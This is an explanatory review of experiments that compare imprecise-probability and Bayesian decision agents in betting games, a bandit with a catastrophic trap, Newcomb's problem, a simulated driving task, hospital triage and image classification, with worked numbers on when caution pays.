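*The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) compares computer players in a betting game. In each game, a player observes four tosses of a simulated coin and can then bet on the fifth. The program draws a price *d* at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads gains 1 − *d* if the coin lands heads and loses *d* if it lands tails. A bet on tails gains *d* if the coin lands tails and loses 1 − *d* if it lands heads. A player that abstains gets nothing. Each test has 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The players' programs treat this chance as fixed but unknown, and they store the result of every toss.

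The Bayesian player starts with a flat prior, so after *k* heads in *n* tosses its probability of heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The imprecise players start with a set of priors that ranges from the equivalent of one imaginary head and 99 imaginary tails to the equivalent of 99 heads and one tail. Their probability of heads therefore ranges from (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 100) to (*k* + 99)/(*n* + 100).

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) works through one decision in which the coin has landed heads 24 times in 25 tosses and the price is 0.55. The Bayesian's probability of heads is 25/27, or about 0.93, while the imprecise players' range is 0.2 to 0.984.

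| Rule | Heads | Tails | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, flat prior | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | Heads |
| Γ-maximin | −0.35 | −0.43 | 0 | Abstain |
| Hurwicz, weight ¼ on the worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 | Heads |
| Hurwicz, weight ¾ on the worst case | −0.15 | −0.24 | 0 | Abstain |
| Ellsberg's rule, weight 0.8 on the worst case | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0 | Abstain |
| Minimax regret (lowest score wins) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.43 | Abstain |
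| Probability in the range closest to ½ | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Tails |
| Interval dominance | permitted | permitted | permitted | Random |

If this coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, paying 0.55 to bet on heads gains 0.35 on average. The Γ-maximin player declines the bet at first because its most pessimistic prior includes 99 imaginary tails. At that rate of heads, it needs about 155 tosses before it accepts.

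Over 1,000 tests with each coin, the Bayesian earned at least as much as every imprecise player, and clearly more with the 0.1 and 0.9 coins. Among the imprecise players, the one using the Hurwicz rule that favors the best case did best, and the Γ-maximin player did worst. The Γ-maximin player abstained in about 77 of every 1,000 games. That number follows from the width of its range, because the player abstains whenever the price falls inside the range. The width is 98/(*n* + 100) after *n* tosses, regardless of the results, so the player abstains in 94 percent of first games but only 16 percent of hundredth games.

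The Γ-maximin player lost little through caution. If all prices are equally likely, someone who knew that the chance of heads was 0.9 would earn an average of 0.41 points per game, or 410 points in a test. The Γ-maximin player lost about 8 of these points by abstaining, mostly in the first 100 games, while the flat-prior Bayesian lost less than 1 point by not knowing the chance at the start. Radzvilas and colleagues reply that even small differences matter when the aim is to beat a competitor.

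The most successful imprecise player, the Hurwicz player with three quarters of the weight on the best case, bets exactly as a precise Bayesian would. It never abstains, and it bets on heads whenever the middle of its range, (*k* + 50)/(*n* + 100), is above the price. A Bayesian who starts with 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails does the same. With the 0.9 coin, the Hurwicz player falls about 3 points short of the flat-prior Bayesian because this prior is slow to change, not because the player uses a set of probabilities. With a fair coin, the slow prior does no harm because its average is already right.

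### Why abstaining didn't prevent losses

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis's summary of the first study, reports that the Bayesian had fewer net losses than players using any of nine imprecise decision rules. A player has a net loss when its total losses so far exceed its total winnings. One would instead expect a cautious player to earn less but lose money less often.

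A player that never bet would never have a net loss. The Γ-maximin player bets occasionally, so it sometimes loses, and it has passed up many of the early winnings that could have covered the loss. The Bayesian also loses individual bets, but it has usually won enough by then to stay ahead. Two cautious rules, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule that favors the worst case, had almost as few net losses as the Bayesian in the comparison with Dempster–Shafer theory.

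Interval dominance did worst on this measure by a large margin. It permits all three choices whenever the price is inside the range, and the program then picks one at random. With the 0.9 coin and a price of 0.55, a random choice earns nothing on average, because the expected gain from heads cancels the expected loss from tails. A version that broke ties by the best case earned much more. The poor result therefore came from the program's random tie-breaking, which interval dominance does not require.

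### Other ways of learning from the tosses

Radzvilas and colleagues used Dempster–Shafer players to test whether a player that narrows its range faster loses less. These players start with a mass of 0.01 on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 uncommitted, and learn by Dempster's rule. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, their range is 0.206 to 0.976, slightly narrower than the other players' 0.2 to 0.984. The Γ-maximin version abstained 76 times instead of 77, and earnings were practically the same as before for every decision rule.

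That result depends on how the program turns tosses into masses. Radzvilas and colleagues included the 100 imaginary tosses in the evidence itself, so 25 real tosses still leave 0.784 of its mass uncommitted, and Dempster's rule had little committed mass to combine. The program could learn faster with another way of assigning the masses, and Radzvilas and colleagues stress that they tested only one.

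Peden and colleagues ran the same test on the alpha-cut update, which drops distributions that predicted the data badly. They used the Hurwicz rule that favors the best case and found no significant improvement. In one of their examples, the coin has landed heads eight times in nine tosses and the price is 0.7. The Bayesian player's probability for heads is 9/11, or 0.82, so it bets on heads. The ordinary imprecise player bets on tails because the middle of its range for heads is 0.53. The alpha-cut player makes a separate cut for each bet, so its lower limit rises from 0.08 to 0.74 for heads, but also from 0.02 to 0.69 for tails. It still bets on tails, which loses 0.2 on average if the true chance of heads is 0.9.

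Peden and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the cut for whichever side has come up more often. This version did as well as the Bayesian player with the 0.1 and 0.9 coins, but it became overconfident with the other three and did badly.

The most successful alternative takes a player's range for the coin's chance of heads from a confidence interval instead of a set of priors. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) tested such players in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to nearly 1, so even a Γ-maximin player would bet on heads at 0.55. The confidence-interval players could match the Bayesian, but only with certain confidence levels and decision rules. Imprecise players can therefore learn quickly enough for this game if their ranges don't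 include so many imaginary tosses.

The game suits the Bayesian. Each coin's chance of heads is fixed, the five coins' chances are spread evenly around one half, no bet can lose more than 1, and players can't run out of money. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a badly biased prior would do worse than many imprecise players. They also suggest letting players bet on the total number of heads in 5,000 tosses, and expect their Bayesian to lose money because it strongly believes the total will be near 2,500. But their Bayesian's flat prior makes every total equally likely, so the example works only against a Bayesian with a different prior, such as one who is sure the coin is fair.

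### A bandit with a trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a test in which an action, unlike a bet in the coin game, can cause a disaster. The paper presents the first working program that learns by the infra-Bayesian update, for bandits and similarly simple problems. As a check, the researchers gave the program a single precise hypothesis in four ordinary bandits, and its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

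In the trap test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other does so with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run is set in a safe or a risky world. In a risky world, every pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The published regret figures imply that this chance is 1 percent and that a run lasts 100 pulls. The 0.7 arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world, while the other arm's is 0.3.

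The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but it assigns no probability to the world being risky. It judges each arm by its value in the worse of the two worlds. The two Bayesian agents do assign a probability to the risky world. One is greedy and always pulls the arm with the highest expected value. The other uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing a model at random according to its current probabilities and acting as if that model were true.

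| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
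| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that thought a trap very unlikely, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. Its advantage was avoiding the trap without being given that prior.

In mostly safe worlds, the agent usually pulled the lower-reward arm, giving up 0.4 per pull to avoid a trap that was rarely there. The medians overstate the difference somewhat because they leave out the rare disasters. Always pulling the higher-reward arm would lose 960 in the one world in a hundred that is risky and nothing in the others, an average of 9.6. Always pulling the lower-reward arm would lose 40 in each safe world, an average of 39.6, so caution loses about four times as much as it saves even with the disasters included.

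These two averages are equal when 4 percent of worlds are risky. A Bayesian that gave the risky world a probability of 5 percent would therefore avoid the higher-reward arm once it was fairly sure which arm that was. The mistaken Bayesian in the test fell into the trap because its prior for the risky world was 1 percent. A designer could have prevented this by raising the prior slightly. The comparison is also one-sided, because the researchers didn't report results for a Bayesian that wrongly expects a trap. In mostly safe worlds, a Bayesian with a prior of 99 percent would pull the lower-reward arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent does, and lose about as much reward.

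### Shifting odds and Newcomb's problem

The same researchers tested the agent on the bandit whose chances of success shift unpredictably at every step, within 0.3–0.7 for the first arm and 0.4–0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It can miss out on at most 0.3 per step, when the first arm is at 0.7 and the second at 0.4. An agent that always pulled the first arm could miss out on up to 0.5.

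Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of a single pair of chances at a corner of the allowed region, so some pulled the wrong arm. The researchers acknowledge that a uniform prior over the region would also lead a Bayesian to choose the second arm, since the arms would then average 0.5 and 0.6. The experiment illustrates how much a Bayesian can depend on its prior, but it doesn't show that a sensible Bayesian would do worse. The infra-Bayesian agent also never changes arms, which protects it from a mechanism that makes the first arm look good and then penalizes switching to it. If the first arm stayed at 0.7 and the second at 0.4, the agent would lose 0.3 per step forever.

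Another test used *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, taking only the closed box is worth 10*a* dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10*a*, so the closed box alone is better when *a* is above 0.55. If *a* is 0.9, the averages are $9 and $2.

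The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better option at every level of accuracy. An agent following *causal decision theory*, which counts only what a choice can cause, would always take both boxes because the prediction has already been made. The infra-Bayesian agent succeeded because it compared whole policies and took into account how the predictor would respond to each. A precise Bayesian could do the same calculation. Representing uncertainty with a set didn't contribute to this success, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against.

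### A car that plans from old data

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must plan from a fixed set of records and can't learn as they go. A simulated car has to cross a small grid. Each step subtracts 1 from its score, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route takes eight steps, three of them through hazard cells, each of which has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash. A crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The chance of crashing on this route is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A detour takes 26 steps and is always safe.

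| Route | Reward if the car arrives | Chance of a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 | 27% | 20.4 |
| Detour | 14 | 0% | 14 |

The records contain 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell. For each cell, the credal agent keeps every crash probability that makes the records at least 15 percent as likely as the best-fitting probability does. If a hazard cell has no recorded crashes, the highest crash probability the agent keeps is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

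This agent judges each route by its *conditional value at risk*, the average result over a chosen worst share of outcomes, here the worst 10 percent of drives. It picks the route for which this average, rather than the expected reward, is best under the least favorable crash probabilities in its set.

Löhr and colleagues compared the credal agent with two agents that use only the best-fitting probabilities. One maximizes expected reward. The other follows the credal agent's 10 percent rule, which makes it an *ablation*, a copy of the system with one part removed to find out what that part does. For each of 150 sets of records, each agent planned a route and drove it 1,000 times.

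The credal agent never crashed, however few observations it had. The agent that maximized expected reward crashed in about 27 percent of drives. The ablated agent avoided the hazard when it had plenty of data, but drove into it when it had little. If a cell has no recorded crashes, its best-fitting crash probability is zero, so even an agent that cares only about its worst drives has no reason to avoid it. If the true crash probability is 0.1, eight observations of a cell include no crash 43 percent of the time.

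The pattern was the same on a larger map. The short route crossed twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2 percent crash probability, and averaged 169.4, compared with 164 for the detour. The ablated agent kept taking the short route until it had 67 observations of each hazard cell, and it was fully safe only from 167 observations. The credal agent took the detour from the first observation.

The comparison with the ablated agent is good evidence that a credal set can protect an agent from dangers missing from its records. But the perfect safety record also depends on the rule about the worst 10 percent. Even if the agent knew that each hazard cell had a crash probability of exactly 0.1, it would take the detour, because the worst tenth of drives on the short route all end in a crash. With the odds known, that choice would reflect risk aversion rather than caution about uncertainty. A Γ-maximin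 agent with the same knowledge would take the short route because its average reward is higher. Löhr and colleagues didn't test an agent that combined the credal set with expected reward, so the results don't show how much of the safety would remain without the 10 percent rule.

Under the task's scoring, the detour loses more points than it saves by preventing crashes. The net loss is 6.4 points per drive, or about 24 points for each crash prevented. A Bayesian who knew the odds would also choose the detour if the crash penalty were more than about 32 points instead of 8. If the designer thinks crashes are that bad, raising the penalty would be a simpler way to get a safe car once there is enough data, though it wouldn't help an agent that still estimates the crash probability at zero.

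The credal agent also needs good data about a safe alternative. Even after 1,000 crash-free observations of an ordinary cell, it allows for a crash probability of up to 0.19 percent there. Over the 25 cells before the goal, the worst-case crash probability is 4.6 percent. With only 20 crash-free observations per cell, it would be 91 percent, and the detour would no longer look safe. Xiao and colleagues' condition for pessimistic learning, that the records must cover at least one good option well, applies here too.

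### Triage and damaged images

Löhr and colleagues also simulated a hospital that can send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis and 8 for putting a healthy patient in intensive care. Some patients with sepsis have unusual symptoms. The training data should contain 120 such cases but include only about 6.

| Program | Average over the costliest cases | Average over all cases |
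|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting probabilities, lowest expected cost | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| Credal set with the worst-case rule | 6.7 | 1.97 |

The credal program cut the cost of the worst cases by about a third and raised the average cost by about a fifth. Applying the same rule to the best-fitting probabilities also reduced the worst costs, but it roughly tripled the average because the program sent nearly everyone to intensive care. A different credal method, which takes its range from ten separately trained networks, had the same problem. Using a set of probabilities that is wide only where data are missing therefore adds much less to the average cost than general caution does. With 30 unusual sepsis cases in the training data instead of 6, the ordinary program's worst-case cost fell to 7.4 and most of the credal program's advantage disappeared.

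In another experiment, programs classified medical images that the researchers had damaged to different degrees. The credal method matched or beat the other methods on the worst losses, and its advantage grew as the damage increased. Widening the set until it contained every distribution made the program give all classes equal probability, whatever the image. This prevented confident mistakes but greatly reduced average performance.

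### Language models and unknown urns

The programs above are cautious because their designers chose a cautious rule, but language models can show a similar attitude without one. The strong preference for known urns in *Sparks of Rationality* doesn't lower a model's expected winnings if the model has no reason to expect more balls of one color in the unknown urn, so the test measures the model's attitude and doesn't show any loss from caution. When the researchers steered the models toward sadness, two small ones became closer to neutral between the urns.

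### Why the results differ

The coin game and the trap bandit differ most in the size of the worst possible loss. A bad bet on the coin loses at most 1, while a player who knew the coin's chance of heads would earn 0.25 to 0.41 per game. A disaster in the trap bandit is a loss of 1,000, and the arm with the higher reward earns only 0.4 more per pull, so making up for one disaster takes 2,500 pulls. Avoiding such a large loss can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely, but avoiding a possible loss of 1 usually isn't.

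The Bayesian's prior also matters, even in the coin game. If a Bayesian starts with 99 imaginary tails and one head, and the coin's true chance of heads is 0.9, it would lose about 15 of the 410 points. The Γ-maximin player, whose set includes this prior and its opposite, would lose about 8. The cautious player does worse than a Bayesian with a good prior but better than one with a very bad prior. The trap test has the same structure with larger numbers. A prior of 1 percent leads to disaster in most runs of that test, and a prior of 5 percent would not.

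A bad prior is much more dangerous in the trap test because early data there are less informative. In the coin game, every toss is informative, and a mistaken player can correct its estimate after a few small losses. In the trap bandit, 50 pulls without a disaster reduce the odds of a risky world by only about 40 percent, and only a disaster would settle whether the world is risky. The driving agents can't correct a mistake at all, because they choose a route from old records and then follow it. A wide set of probabilities is most useful in the trap and driving tests. In the coin game, it mainly delays the use of evidence that the player already has.
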